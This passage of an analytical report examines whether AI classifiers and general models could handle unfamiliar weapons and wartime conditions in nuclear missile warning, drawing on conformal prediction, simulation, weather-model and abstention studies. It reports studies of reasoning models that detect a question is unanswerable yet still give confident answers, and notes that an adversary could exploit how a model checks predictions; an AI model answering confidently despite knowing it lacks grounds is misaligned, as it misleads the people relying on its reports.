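This correction requires the change to be purely a covariate shift, and the new conditions must not produce readings that were impossible in the calibration data. Engineers must also know the weights, or estimate them from many unlabelled readings taken under the new conditions. Tibshirani and colleagues used the true weights in the test, which they knew because they had created the shift themselves.

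Weighting also reduces the amount of useful data. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 calibration tracks are of types rare in wartime and have a weight of 0.1 each, while the other ten are of common types and have a weight of 90 each. A standard formula divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights, which makes the 1,000 tracks worth only about 12 equally weighted tracks. Results would then vary widely from one calibration set to another.

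Later work relaxes some of the requirements. *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (2025) also allows the meaning of readings to change, but it too uses a sample from the new conditions. *JAWS* (2022) describes a version by Barber and colleagues for unknown changes, which uses weights fixed in advance. That version's guarantee weakens as the data drift, by an amount nobody could calculate before a war. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) notes that the standard method also assumes the new distribution is fixed beforehand and does not depend on the calibration data. An opponent who learned how a warning system worked and planned around it would violate this assumption.

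On its own, no version helps with a new class, because the sets contain only classes on the classifier's list. The forced-choice object would get a set containing only "space launch", which looks like the most certain result the method can give.

### Acting without a safe mode

Lohn argues that detecting unfamiliar inputs has limited value if a system has no safe mode. Driver-assistance software can hand control to the driver, but a car with no steering wheel and a sleeping passenger must swerve or continue, however unfamiliar the scene. A system can sometimes rely on other sensors when one component is in doubt, but it then depends on fewer parts. Lohn's objection applies well to missile warning, because ignoring an unfamiliar object may mean missing an attack, while issuing an alert may raise a false alarm.

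From 2019 to 2023, the American military research agency DARPA ran a programme called SAIL-ON to study how AI systems react to unexpected changes. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes its method. Ten teams built AI agents and six other teams tested them, mostly in games such as Monopoly and Minecraft but also in image recognition. In each trial, the testers changed the rules or the environment without telling the agent when. They measured how soon the agent detected the change and how well it performed afterwards, compared with an ordinary agent. The testers kept the changes secret from the designers, because designers cannot test their own systems with changes that are truly unexpected.

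Good performance after a change did not depend directly on detecting the change accurately. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports that one Monopoly agent won 76 per cent of its games when nothing changed. It won 82 per cent in one group of changes, where its detection accuracy was 32 per cent, and 29 per cent in another, where its detection accuracy was 48 per cent. Some agents coped because their methods did not rely on whatever had changed. Describing the change correctly did not help agents much either.

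Missile warning is harder than these games. A game-playing agent can try a move and learn from the result, but Holder and colleagues note that systems which only classify inputs need someone to supply the correct answers. An agent that misses a change in Monopoly may also have dozens of games left in which to adapt. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) describes the programme's military test, in which an agent scored 1 for winning and 0.5 for detecting the surprise and aborting the mission. A warning crew does not have that fallback, because it cannot abort an incoming attack.

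A crew has other fallbacks. Suppose fighting has destroyed the radars along a route, and one infrared satellite detects a faint moving source that matches no known category. If the source is a weapon, it will arrive in 15 minutes.

| Fallback | If the object is a weapon | If the object is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the raw data to people | They may recognise the danger, if they are not overloaded | They may dismiss it, or raise a false alarm themselves |
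| Lower the stated confidence | An automatic threshold may discard the track | The risk of a false alarm falls |
| Use a simpler physics-based tracker | The crew gets a rough direction and a large danger area | The crew may get a convincing track of something that is not a missile |
| Wait | The crew loses part of its 15 minutes | A brief reflection or glitch disappears |

Passing unfamiliar data to people works only if the detector flags few events. At 6,500 potential events a month, a detector that flags 1 per cent gives the crew about two a day. If wartime conditions raised the rate to between 16 and 32 per cent, as real radar images did in the test by Rainey and colleagues, the crew would get between 1,000 and 2,100 flags a month even without more launches. People may also be less reliable with new weapons than with new games. Holder and colleagues report that humans still outperformed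 AI agents in *NovPhy* (2023), which changes the physics of a game like Angry Birds, but players can draw on a lifetime of experience with falling objects. No operator has experience of a nuclear glider attack.

A system that lowers its confidence still has to report a number, and "50 per cent" would be misleading because it implies that a missile is as likely as not. The flag is itself evidence of a new weapon, and its strength depends on how often harmless tracks also trigger it. Suppose the detector flags 90 per cent of new weapons and 1 per cent of harmless tracks. The likelihood ratio is 90, so if the odds of a weapon were 1 to 1,200 before the flag, the chance after it is 7 per cent. If wartime conditions cause the detector to flag 30 per cent of harmless tracks, the ratio falls to 3 and the chance to 0.25 per cent, given the same starting odds. The 90 per cent is a guess in both cases,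 since nobody has a sample of new weapons.

A physics-based tracker can follow an object without categorising it, as long as engineers allow for enough acceleration, but its predictions are vague. If the object might turn in either direction at 3 m/s², the predicted position ten minutes ahead could be wrong by 540 km to either side. A single satellite also measures direction but not distance, so the tracker needs an assumed altitude to calculate speed. The crew can use this fallback to estimate where the object is going, but not to determine whether it carries a warhead.

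Waiting is useful only if it will bring better evidence. Another minute of data would reduce random noise and might reveal drag, but it would not correct a bias in the only working sensor. If a second satellite will have the object in view in two minutes, waiting for it would use less than a seventh of the time available and could add independent evidence. If no other sensor can observe the route, the crew would gain much less by waiting.

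The crew could run the physics-based tracker and examine the raw data while it waited. Whether to issue an alert then depends on who receives it. If missing an attack is C times as bad as a false alarm, an alert is worthwhile when:

chance of an attack > 1 ÷ (1 + C)

If a message only asks a crew to look again, a false alarm does little harm and C might be 1,000. The threshold is then about 0.1 per cent, so an estimate of either 7 or 0.25 per cent justifies the message. A false alert to a president in a crisis could itself contribute to a nuclear war. If C were only 10, the threshold would be about 9 per cent and neither estimate would reach it. Lohn's objection therefore applies mainly to the later decisions. At the first step, the software can flag the object for the crew or point another sensor at it without committing anyone to a conclusion. By the time a president has to decide, there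 may be no safe option left, and labelling the object unfamiliar does not show which mistake would be worse.

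## Whether simulation, more data and larger models prepare a system for new conditions

Engineers can also try to make fewer inputs unfamiliar by simulating weapons and conditions that nobody has recorded, collecting more real recordings, or training a larger model. Few tests of these methods on missile-warning data are public, but researchers have measured how well they work on radar images, photographs and weather data.

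### Building a signature from physics

To simulate an object's signature, engineers need a model of the object and a model of the sensor. Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, describe the process for radar images of ten military vehicles:

1. Take a 3D model of each vehicle and give every surface a material with known reflective properties.
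2. Trace radar rays as they bounce between the vehicle and the ground, and add up what returns to the antenna.
3. Repeat this from three heights and at every half degree around the vehicle, which gives 21,600 images.
4. Add the blurring and noise of the real sensor.
5. Each time training uses an image, randomly change its noise, background, resolution and the vehicle's position.

The last step, domain randomisation, varies the training images. If they vary enough, a real image may look like one more variation. For an infrared satellite, engineers would replace the ray tracing with a calculation of how hot the object gets, so any error in a glider's estimated brightness would enter the training data through that calculation.

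The ray tracing takes about seven minutes on one graphics card, so the team could test how much the simulated ground mattered. They trained a separate classifier on each version of the ground and tested it on real radar images. Accuracy was 77.9 per cent with no radar reflections between vehicle and ground, 79.4 per cent with perfectly flat ground, and between 82.3 and 86.4 per cent with nine kinds of rough ground. Training on a mix of all nine gave 86.5 per cent, as good as the best single ground, without the team needing to know which ground was right.

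That is a good result for randomisation, but the team had to know that ground reflections mattered. The classifiers trained without them had the same random changes in noise and background as the others, but those changes did not make up for the missing reflections.

The American military has tried simulation for hypersonic weapons. In February 2024, SpaceNews reported that the Space Development Agency, which is building the low-orbit tracking satellites, had given EpiSci a two-year, $1.6 million contract for software to detect and track hypersonic missiles. EpiSci planned to use missile-defence simulators from Raytheon, a contractor that is also one of its investors. The simulators can imitate video feeds from several satellites, and EpiSci would start with one and gradually add more. Its technical director, Samuel Hess, said the software would have to find small targets in a wide area that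 also contains airliners, and follow them from one satellite's images to the next.

Raytheon was to provide both the training data and the evaluation data, according to SpaceWatch.Global. If both come from the same simulator, a high score shows only that the software has learned the simulator. If a simulated glider were 17 times too bright in training, the test would contain the same error. SpaceNews also mentions testing on data from sensors in orbit, which would be a much better check if the data included real hypersonic flights.

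*U.S. bolsters defense against hypersonic missile threat to homeland* (The Watch, 2024) quotes a press release in which EpiSci promises systems that will "adapt to never-before-seen targets". None of these accounts gives an accuracy figure for familiar or new targets.

### From simulated images to real ones

The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when a model trained on simulated data is used on real data. Radar images of vehicles are well suited to measuring it because there are public collections of labeled real images. One collection, SAMPLE, pairs real images of ten vehicles with simulated versions of the same views, with 806 pairs for training and 539 for testing, so researchers can train a classifier on the simulated images and test it on the real ones.

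| Simulated training data | Accuracy on real images |
|---|---|
| SAMPLE, with several techniques to improve generalisation | Almost 95 per cent |
| The same approach in slightly less favourable conditions | 66 per cent |
| MOCEM simulator | 80.6 per cent |
| Salsa simulator | 86.4 per cent |
| MOCEM and Salsa together | 87.9 per cent |

The last three rows come from Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025), *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, who tested on a different collection, MSTAR. They argue that SAMPLE is too easy because its makers matched each simulated vehicle closely to the real one and its images cover only 70 of the 360 degrees around a vehicle. An agency simulating a foreign weapon could not measure the weapon first to get such a match. Camus and colleagues used ordinary 3D models from the internet and generic materials, which is closer to what such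 an agency could do, although they did copy the real sensor's characteristics.

The two simulators used the same 3D models and materials, and the learning method was the same, so the 5.8-percentage-point gap between them came from the simulators' assumptions. Using both helped a little, presumably because each corrected some of the other's errors. But both rely on the same basic approximations of how radio waves scatter, so they probably share other errors that combining them cannot remove. Most of the team work for the company that develops both simulators. They report similar results on a second set of real images that they had not seen beforehand, with different targets and a different radar.

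In many of the remaining mistakes, the classifier confused similar vehicles. It labelled 20 per cent of the images of the T-72 tank as the T-62, an older tank. Treating the two as one category raised overall accuracy to 92 per cent. A warning system might likewise be more reliable at recognising that an object is a missile than at identifying its type.

Some researchers use a second network to make simulated images look more real, and have reached almost 95 per cent accuracy that way. The second network needs real images to learn from, and Camus and colleagues report that it cannot improve images of a vehicle missing from its training data. It is therefore least useful for a weapon that nobody has recorded.

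A single accuracy figure can also be misleading. Rainey and colleagues trained networks that differed only in their starting points, yet the networks' accuracy on real images varied widely. Engineers with no real images of a new weapon could not tell which network to use.

### Removing the strongest storms

Weather researchers have run the kind of experiment that would be most useful for missile warning. They removed the extreme cases from a model's training data, retrained it, and tested it on those cases. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which used FourCastNet, an AI model that forecasts the global weather six hours at a time. The researchers prepared five versions of its 1979–2015 training data, trained five models on each, and tested them on 20 tropical cyclones of Category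 5, the strongest class, from 2018 to 2023.

| Training data | What was missing | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, but slightly too weak |
| Random cut | 25 per cent of the data, but no strong storms | About as good as with full data |
| No strong storms | The 25 per cent of the data with Category 3 to 5 storms in the tropics | Far too weak |
| No strong Pacific storms | Strong storms in the western Pacific only | Much better in that ocean than with no strong storms at all |
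| No strong Atlantic storms | Strong storms in the North Atlantic only | Much better in that ocean than with no strong storms at all |

The random cut rules out the explanation that the models trained without strong storms had too little data. Stronger storms have lower pressure at their centres. In these data, Category 5 means a pressure below 970 hectopascals, and the third training set contained no tropical pressure below 988. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, nearly all forecasts from the first two groups of models went below 970, while those from the models trained without strong storms stayed above 980. When these models started from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, they forecast that it would weaken.

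The models predicted the storms' paths about as well as the others did, and they scored similarly on ordinary weather and weaker storms. An agency that tested only on these measures would have missed the problem and considered all the models equally good.

The training data without strong tropical storms still included many mid-latitude storms with very low pressure, but these did not help the models predict strong tropical ones. Mid-latitude storms get their energy mainly from the contrast between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from condensing water vapour, so wind and pressure are related differently in each. Strong storms from another tropical ocean did help, because they work in the same way. But models trained without strong Pacific storms matched those trained on all the data on only 3 of the 13 Pacific storms.

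A familiar missile launched from a new site is somewhat like a cyclone in another ocean, so recordings from other sites should help. A glider is more like the storm from the middle latitudes, because it shares some measurements with a ballistic warhead, such as speed, but its motion follows different rules. In one respect, a classifier has an easier task than a weather model. It only has to put an object in the right category, so it may still recognise a missile whose plume is brighter than any in its training data. The cyclone experiment also used only one model and one kind of extreme weather, and an adversary, unlike a storm, can deliberately act in unexpected ways.

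*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, more successful experiment. The researchers trained a model to generate whole rainstorms in Texas, withholding the 96 most extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey, from the training data. For a typical withheld storm, 34 per cent of the generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and the real peak rainfall. However, the model received the first hours of each storm and an instruction to produce an extreme one, so the experiment did not test whether it could recognise that an extreme storm was coming.

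Such a generator might still be useful for making training data. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) suggest this use for a different method, which makes small changes to a real storm's starting conditions until a weather model turns it into an extreme one. They altered Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, so that it turned west as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. An equivalent method for missiles could produce unusual ballistic flights from recorded ones, but it could not produce a glide unless engineers added the glider's lift and drag.

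### Accuracy on a line

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested image classifiers on new photographs collected in the same way as the original ImageNet test set. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the classifiers that did better on the old photographs also did better on the new ones, and the relationship between the two accuracies was nearly linear. Later researchers found similar relationships for many other shifts, but not all.

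On such a line, a better ordinary model is also better under shift, but only by the amount the line predicts. Effective robustness is accuracy beyond that prediction:

effective robustness = accuracy under shift − accuracy that the line predicts

Suppose a group of track classifiers follows this line:

accuracy with damaged sensors = 1.2 × ordinary accuracy − 40

The line predicts that a classifier with 90 per cent ordinary accuracy will score 68 per cent with damaged sensors. If it scores 75 per cent, its effective robustness is 7 points. A larger classifier with 95 per cent ordinary accuracy that scores 74 per cent is still better than most in the group, but its effective robustness is zero because 74 per cent is what the line predicts.

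For years, few image classifiers scored far above the line. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images and their captions. OpenAI compared it with ResNet-101, an older network trained on ImageNet. Both scored 76.2 per cent on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the same kinds of object, ResNet-101 scored 37.7 per cent and CLIP scored 88.9 per cent. Because their ordinary accuracy was equal, the line predicts the same score for both, so CLIP's effective robustness was about 51 points higher.

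These tests measure whether a model can recognise familiar categories in an unfamiliar form. They do not show how it would handle objects that belong to no known category.

### Scale or similar examples?

CLIP's training images came from the internet, which contains many drawings. Its success could therefore mean either that training on a large amount of data prepares a model for new conditions, or that its training data already included drawings.

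Alex Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, tested several possible causes of CLIP's robustness and found that the diversity of the training images mattered most, while the captions and the training method contributed little. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2024), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, removed the training images most similar to the test images and retrained CLIP. Accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so close matches do not fully explain CLIP's performance.

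*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025) strengthened the case that models depend on having similar examples in their training data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues separated natural photographs from drawings and other renditions and trained CLIP models on each. They found that much of CLIP's usual accuracy on renditions depends on having renditions in its training data. They had removed a whole style, while the earlier study had removed only the closest matches, which probably explains the different conclusions.

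In the same year, *LAION-C*, by Li, Klein and colleagues, tested models on six artificial distortions designed to be rare even on the internet. These were difficult for current models, but the best models matched or beat the best human observers. Large models can therefore handle some new distortions, although every distorted object belonged to a category the models had learned.

Weather researchers have had a similar argument. In April 2024 a storm dropped 60 mm of rain on the Dubai area in 12 hours. GraphCast, an AI model whose training data for that area included at most 33 mm, forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways it could have done so: extrapolation, which is learning about extreme events from weaker ones in the same place, and translocation, which is learning from equally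 strong events elsewhere that have the same physical causes.

To find out which, they changed the training data so that similar storms in other regions never exceeded 30 mm of rain, left the Dubai records unchanged, and trained GraphCast further on the altered data. Its forecast for Dubai dropped to slightly above 30 mm, though it still predicted the wind patterns correctly. This is good evidence for translocation, but the test was harsher than removing the storms would have been. The altered records combined real winds and moisture with false rainfall, so the model may have learned a false upper limit.

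Other researchers dispute the claim that AI models cannot go beyond the records they were trained on. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that AI models underestimated record heat, cold and wind. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) replied in *Beyond the record* that the models in that study each gave a single forecast, which tends to be an average of the possible outcomes. If a forecaster correctly gives 39 and 43 degrees equal chances for tomorrow and forecasts the average of 41, the forecast will be two degrees too low whenever the temperature reaches 43.

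Van Velthoven and colleagues tested AI models that produce many possible forecasts. These models forecast record heat and cold better than a leading physics-based system at almost every range from two to ten days, but their advantage for wind shrank as the records became more extreme. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for heat. Studies disagree partly because of their methods, since *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that the choice of measure changes which models score best.

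These results fit with translocation, because Van Velthoven and colleagues define a record separately for each place and month, and a temperature that has never occurred in one place may be common in another. The averaging problem also cannot explain the cyclone experiment, because all its models were tested on the same storms and only those trained without strong storms failed so badly.

Larger or better models may fix errors that do not come from missing examples. FuXi, another AI model, forecast only about 25 mm of rain for Dubai five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead. Its training data were the same for both forecasts, so missing examples cannot explain the difference. Sun and colleagues attribute it mainly to smoothing, a tendency of some networks to blur small, intense features. Recent models are very good at locating storms. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and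 colleagues (2026) found that one AI model located about 90 per cent of the 41 storms they scored in 2025 better than a leading physics-based system, but still underestimated peak winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model that was also trained on a dedicated cyclone database and forecast storm strength better than specialised regional models did.

The evidence suggests that scale helps most when the additional data include something similar to the new case. CLIP's training data included many drawings from the internet, and GraphCast's included storms from around the world. No comparable source exists for infrared recordings of nuclear attacks. A larger model trained on the same missile archive might make better use of faint signals, but the archive would still contain only about five real events a month and no attack.

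### What 300 successful trials establish

Suppose a warning system passes 300 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent, and a higher failure rate would make it even less likely. Engineers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. When no test fails, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.

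| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate consistent with them, at 95 per cent confidence | Time to collect them at five real events a month |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5 per cent | 6 months |
| 300 | 1 per cent | 5 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent | 50 years |

The limit applies only to conditions like those in the tests. If the tests cover 70 per cent of the situations that arise in a war, and the system fails in all the others, its overall failure rate could be almost 31 per cent, even after 300 successful trials.

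A simulator could run 300,000 trials overnight and lower the limit to 0.001 per cent, but only for simulated conditions. In the 2026 radar study by Camus and colleagues, the error rate was about 6 per cent on new simulated images and 13 per cent on real ones. More simulated tests would have made the 6 per cent estimate more precise, but would not have shown that the error rate was higher on real images.

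Engineers could test for new weapons by withholding one missile type at a time, as Sun and colleagues did with strong storms. This would be much more informative than an ordinary test, but it would produce few trials. If the archive contained 12 types and the classifier recognised each one when it was withheld, that would be only 12 trials, however many recordings there were of each type. The failure rate on new types could still be as high as 22 per cent. That estimate assumes that the next weapon is a random draw from the same population, but its designers may have made it different on purpose.

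### Which wartime cases more data could reach

| Case | Could more data or simulation prepare a system? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar missile from a new site or direction | Mostly | Recordings from elsewhere should transfer, and simulation can vary the viewing angle |
| Destroyed or partly damaged radar | Mostly | Engineers can blank parts of real recordings during training |
| Data from new low-orbit satellites | Yes, over time | Peacetime launches will fill the archive |
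| Jamming | Partly | Simulation can add noise and bias, but an opponent chooses the amounts |
| Hypersonic glider | Partly | The physics of gliding is well known, but the glider's brightness and manoeuvres are uncertain |
| Data after a nuclear explosion | Partly | Simulations can be checked only against tests from 1962 and earlier |
| Weapon of an unforeseen type | Only if it resembles something in the data | Nobody knows what to simulate |
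| Orbital weapon on a satellite rocket, before it brakes | Hardly at all | The sensor data may be the same as for a satellite launch |
| Warhead type on a DF-26 | No, if the flight is identical | The sensors do not measure the difference |
| Cause of a satellite's silence | Only partly | More data can improve the estimated fault rate, but no archive shows how often silence precedes a nuclear attack |

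Sensors would record useful information about the glider, but the training data contain too few examples of it. Better simulations and real test flights could supply more. For the orbital weapon, however, the sensor data may not contain the information the system needs until the braking burn, so neither a larger model nor more launch recordings would help much before then.

New recordings also help correct simulations. Camus and colleagues concluded that real measurements seem more useful for adjusting a simulator and checking the trained model than as training examples. A few well-measured glider flights would add little to an archive of thousands of tracks, but engineers could use them to determine which estimate of a glider's brightness is right, then correct every simulated glider in the training data.

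## Whether general reasoning makes up for missing experience

People often handle something new by reasoning from what they already know. Some recent AI models can do something similar, so a capable enough model might recognise a new weapon without having received a recording of one. The candidates are general-purpose models, which developers train on broad data for many tasks. They include large language models, which learn mainly from text, and vision-language models, which also accept images.

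The case for relying on them has four premises:

1. Narrow warning systems fail under distribution shift because they have learned from too few kinds of event.
2. General-purpose models have learned from far more, including much of what people have written about gliders, orbital weapons and false alarms.
3. That learning carries over to situations the models have never met.
4. It carries over to missile warning in particular, with its sensors, deadlines and adversary.

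If all four are true, enough capability removes the concern about distribution shift.

Broad learning could at best correct failures that come from missing examples or missing ideas. There is good evidence that narrow systems fail for lack of examples. Weather models trained without strong tropical storms, for instance, failed on them. The radar that reported the moon as an attack in 1960 had not learned from data at all, but engineers with broader knowledge might have thought of the moon. More experience doesn't help when a sensor is gone, or when a weapon and a satellite launch produce the same readings.

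### Knowing about a glider and recognising one

Public studies of glide vehicles give speeds, altitudes and calculated brightness. A language model that has learned from them can explain why a glider levels off at about 50 km, which a classifier trained on ballistic flights cannot do. But a satellite sends brightness values from a few pixels, and a model that can explain a glider's flight may still be unable to recognise one from those values.

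*ThermEval* (Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 25 vision-language models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, read an unfamiliar kind of image. It used about 55,000 questions about thermal images, in which brightness or colour represents temperature. Most models could tell a thermal image from an ordinary photograph but did much worse when they had to read or compare temperatures. Some gave a person's temperature as 36.8°C, the normal value for a human body, instead of working it out from the image. Models of all sizes made such mistakes.

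The 36.8°C error is worrying because the model used correct general knowledge in place of what the sensor had measured. A warning model could make the same mistake by calling a southbound rocket a satellite launch, since nearly all of them are. Further training on thermal examples brought one model close to human level on several tasks, though Shrivastava and colleagues still consider the models too unreliable for real use. A warning agency lacks such examples for a new weapon.

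Other results are mixed. *RGB-Th-Bench* (2025) tested 19 models on pairs of visible and thermal images and found that even the strongest struggled, partly because their training data contained few thermal images with expert captions. *Thermo-VL* (2026) is more encouraging. On its own set of questions about thermal images alone, four general models scored between 78 and 86 per cent, and a model adapted to thermal images scored 82 per cent. On paired visible and thermal images, the adapted model scored 89 per cent and the general models scored between 76 and 86 per cent. The results of *Thermo-VL* and *ThermEval* may differ because *ThermEval* requires models to give temperatures, which they can't infer from shapes.

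Radar images are also hard for these models. Li and Xu (2025), in *Reframing SAR Target Recognition as Visual Reasoning*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o classify objects in radar images by reasoning step by step and choosing from a list of candidates. They concluded that the approach was feasible but also documented failures. A new weapon would not be on the list of candidates. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *XLSAR-Bench*, set a harder test, with ten tasks such as counting and locating objects in 405 complete radar scenes that averaged 7,153 pixels wide. General models and models adapted to radar images both had trouble with whole scenes and with small targets. Shrinking a scene of that size to 1,000 pixels across would reduce a seven-pixel ship to one pixel. Cutting the scene into pieces would preserve the ship but lose its surroundings.

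These tests are only a rough guide to missile warning, although a missile in a wide satellite image is also a small target. Their images show people, streets, ships and land, where shape matters, whereas a distant missile is a moving point, and most of the information is in its speed and changing brightness. A general model might do better with a table of those measurements than with pictures. No public test of a general model on missile-warning data is known, so nobody outside the agencies can say how well one would do with either.

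The best reply to the objection is that a general model could write a program to simulate a glide from the published equations for lift and drag, then check whether an observed object slows down in the same way. This could let it recognise a glider without any recordings of one. The method should work better for motion, where the physics is well understood, than for brightness, where published calculations for the same vehicle differ by a factor of 17. To simulate a weapon that nobody has described, the model would first have to invent the design.

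### Games with no instructions

The most striking evidence that learning carries over to new situations comes from the games described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), which the designers built so that earlier knowledge would be of little use. A player gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a few possible actions, but no rules or stated goal. It must work out by trial what the actions do and what counts as winning, and then win. The games rely only on basic ideas such as objects, gravity and simple geometry, and those used for official scores deliberately differ from the published examples.

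The score depends on how many actions the player needs:

score for a level = (actions a person needs ÷ actions the AI needs)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that doesn't finish gets nothing. When the foundation released the games in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50 per cent.

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that passes each frame to the model and carries out its moves. The standard one treats every developer's model alike and carries forward only the notes the model selects, so this is the score to use when comparing Astra with other models. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own methods for preserving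 the model's hidden reasoning and condensing long histories. In a run with that harness, it needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96 per cent of levels.

This is strong evidence that a current model can learn some unfamiliar rules quickly. It also undercuts part of the foundation's claim in *ARC-AGI-3*, written in March, that AI reasoning works only where a model already has enough knowledge of the subject and gets exact feedback on whether it is right. Astra succeeded with little knowledge of the particular games, although it still got the feedback. Its result showed within six months that the March score was not proof of a lasting limit.

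Astra may have practised on similar games. ARC Prize believes that models had practised on material similar to its two earlier tests, whether by accident or on purpose. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used those tests' numbering of colours in its reasoning, although its instructions didn't mention it. Making the scored games unlike the public ones reduces this risk, but ARC Prize doesn't say what Astra was trained on.

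The larger problem is how much the games differ from missile warning.

| | ARC-AGI-3 | Missile warning |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Every action produces a new frame, and a level ends when the player wins | The correct answer may come only when the warheads land |
| Practice | An easy first level introduces the rules, and some games have an undo button | A first attack allows no rehearsal |
| Time | Nothing changes until the player acts | The missile keeps flying |
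| Rules | The same action in the same state always has the same result | Readings are noisy, and sensors may fail partway through |
| Opponent | Nobody is trying to mislead the player | An attacker may choose the conditions and supply false data |
| Can it be solved? | At least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it | The data may not contain the answer |

The last row matters most. If fewer than two of a game's testers could finish it, the designers sent it back for revision, so a player who explores well can find the information it needs. A warning system watching an orbital weapon on a satellite rocket may have no such information to find until the weapon brakes. It also has few ways to explore. It can point another sensor at the object or prompt someone to telephone the other government, but it can't push the object to see what it does.

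A model could probably practise on simulated wars, where it would get feedback and as many attempts as engineers wanted. It might pick up useful habits, such as checking whether a radar still works before treating a lack of detections as evidence that no missiles are coming. Astra showed one such habit in a version of the test that let it run its own code. It wrote programs to predict how guards would move in a maze game, and another to check its predictions against what happened. But the guards followed fixed rules. An opponent who knew how the model checked its predictions could behave as predicted until it was too late to respond.

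### Recognising that no answer fits

Sometimes the right response to a track is to say that none of the available explanations fits, or that the evidence doesn't favour any of them. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can do this by putting more than 35,000 unanswerable questions to 20 models. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog but leaves out the dog's weight, which the dose depends on. They made some of the questions by deleting essential facts from maths and science problems.

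Larger models were hardly better than small ones at declining to answer. Models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning were worse, declining about 24 per cent less often on average than versions without it. Some output intermediate reasoning that expressed doubt but still gave a definite answer. One likely cause is that this training uses problems that always have a correct final answer and rewards models for reaching it, so it never rewards them for declining.

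Later work separates detecting a problem from acting on it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models detect internally that a problem can't be solved but fail to report it. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) measures how often models decline to answer after detecting that information is missing. If a warning model detected that 80 of 100 strange tracks fitted no category, but declined to label only 20 of those 80, the crew would still get definite labels for 80 tracks, including 60 that the model had detected as fitting no category.

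The models in *AbstentionBench* date from 2024 and early 2025. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models in a way that closely resembles the appearance of a new class. They wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from research on the Arctic, each with an option to abstain. They then replaced the correct answer with a wrong one and asked again. A model that could detect that the right answer was missing should have abstained far more often the second time. On average, abstention rose by only about 5 percentage points.

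| Model | Abstains when the correct answer is listed | Abstains when it is missing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.0 per cent | 74.1 per cent | 1.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1 per cent | 46.9 per cent | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4 per cent | 10.3 per cent | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.2 per cent | 2.1 per cent | About 10 |

The last column is a likelihood ratio, the factor by which an abstention raises the odds that the correct answer is missing. For Astra it is only 1.2. Sol's ratio looks much better, but it depends on a single abstention among the questions that had a correct answer. When the correct answer was missing, Sol still picked a wrong option 98 per cent of the time.

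Astra's caution was not pointless. The published rates imply that when the correct answer was listed and Astra chose to answer, it was right about nine times in ten. It seems to have abstained mainly when it didn't know the answer, which is sensible behaviour on obscure questions, but it was much less able to tell that the list itself was faulty. A new weapon is a fault in the list. (Automated checks, not Arctic specialists, verified the questions, so some of the supposedly wrong answers may be defensible.)

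*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models tools and 263 tasks to complete. Each task had a second version in which one change made it wrong to go ahead. A model passed a pair only if it completed the first version and held back on the second. The best model passed 59.5 per cent of the pairs. These models came out before Astra, so newer ones may do better.

The type of problem made a large difference. Models passed about 67 per cent of the pairs in which they lacked a necessary tool and 56 per cent of those in which a tool failed, but only 28 per cent of those with conflicting evidence, such as a file dated 2024 that a register listed as 2025. If this pattern held for missile warning, a general model would handle a failed radar better than two working sensors that disagreed. A model that completed a task was, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back on the other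 version in the pair.

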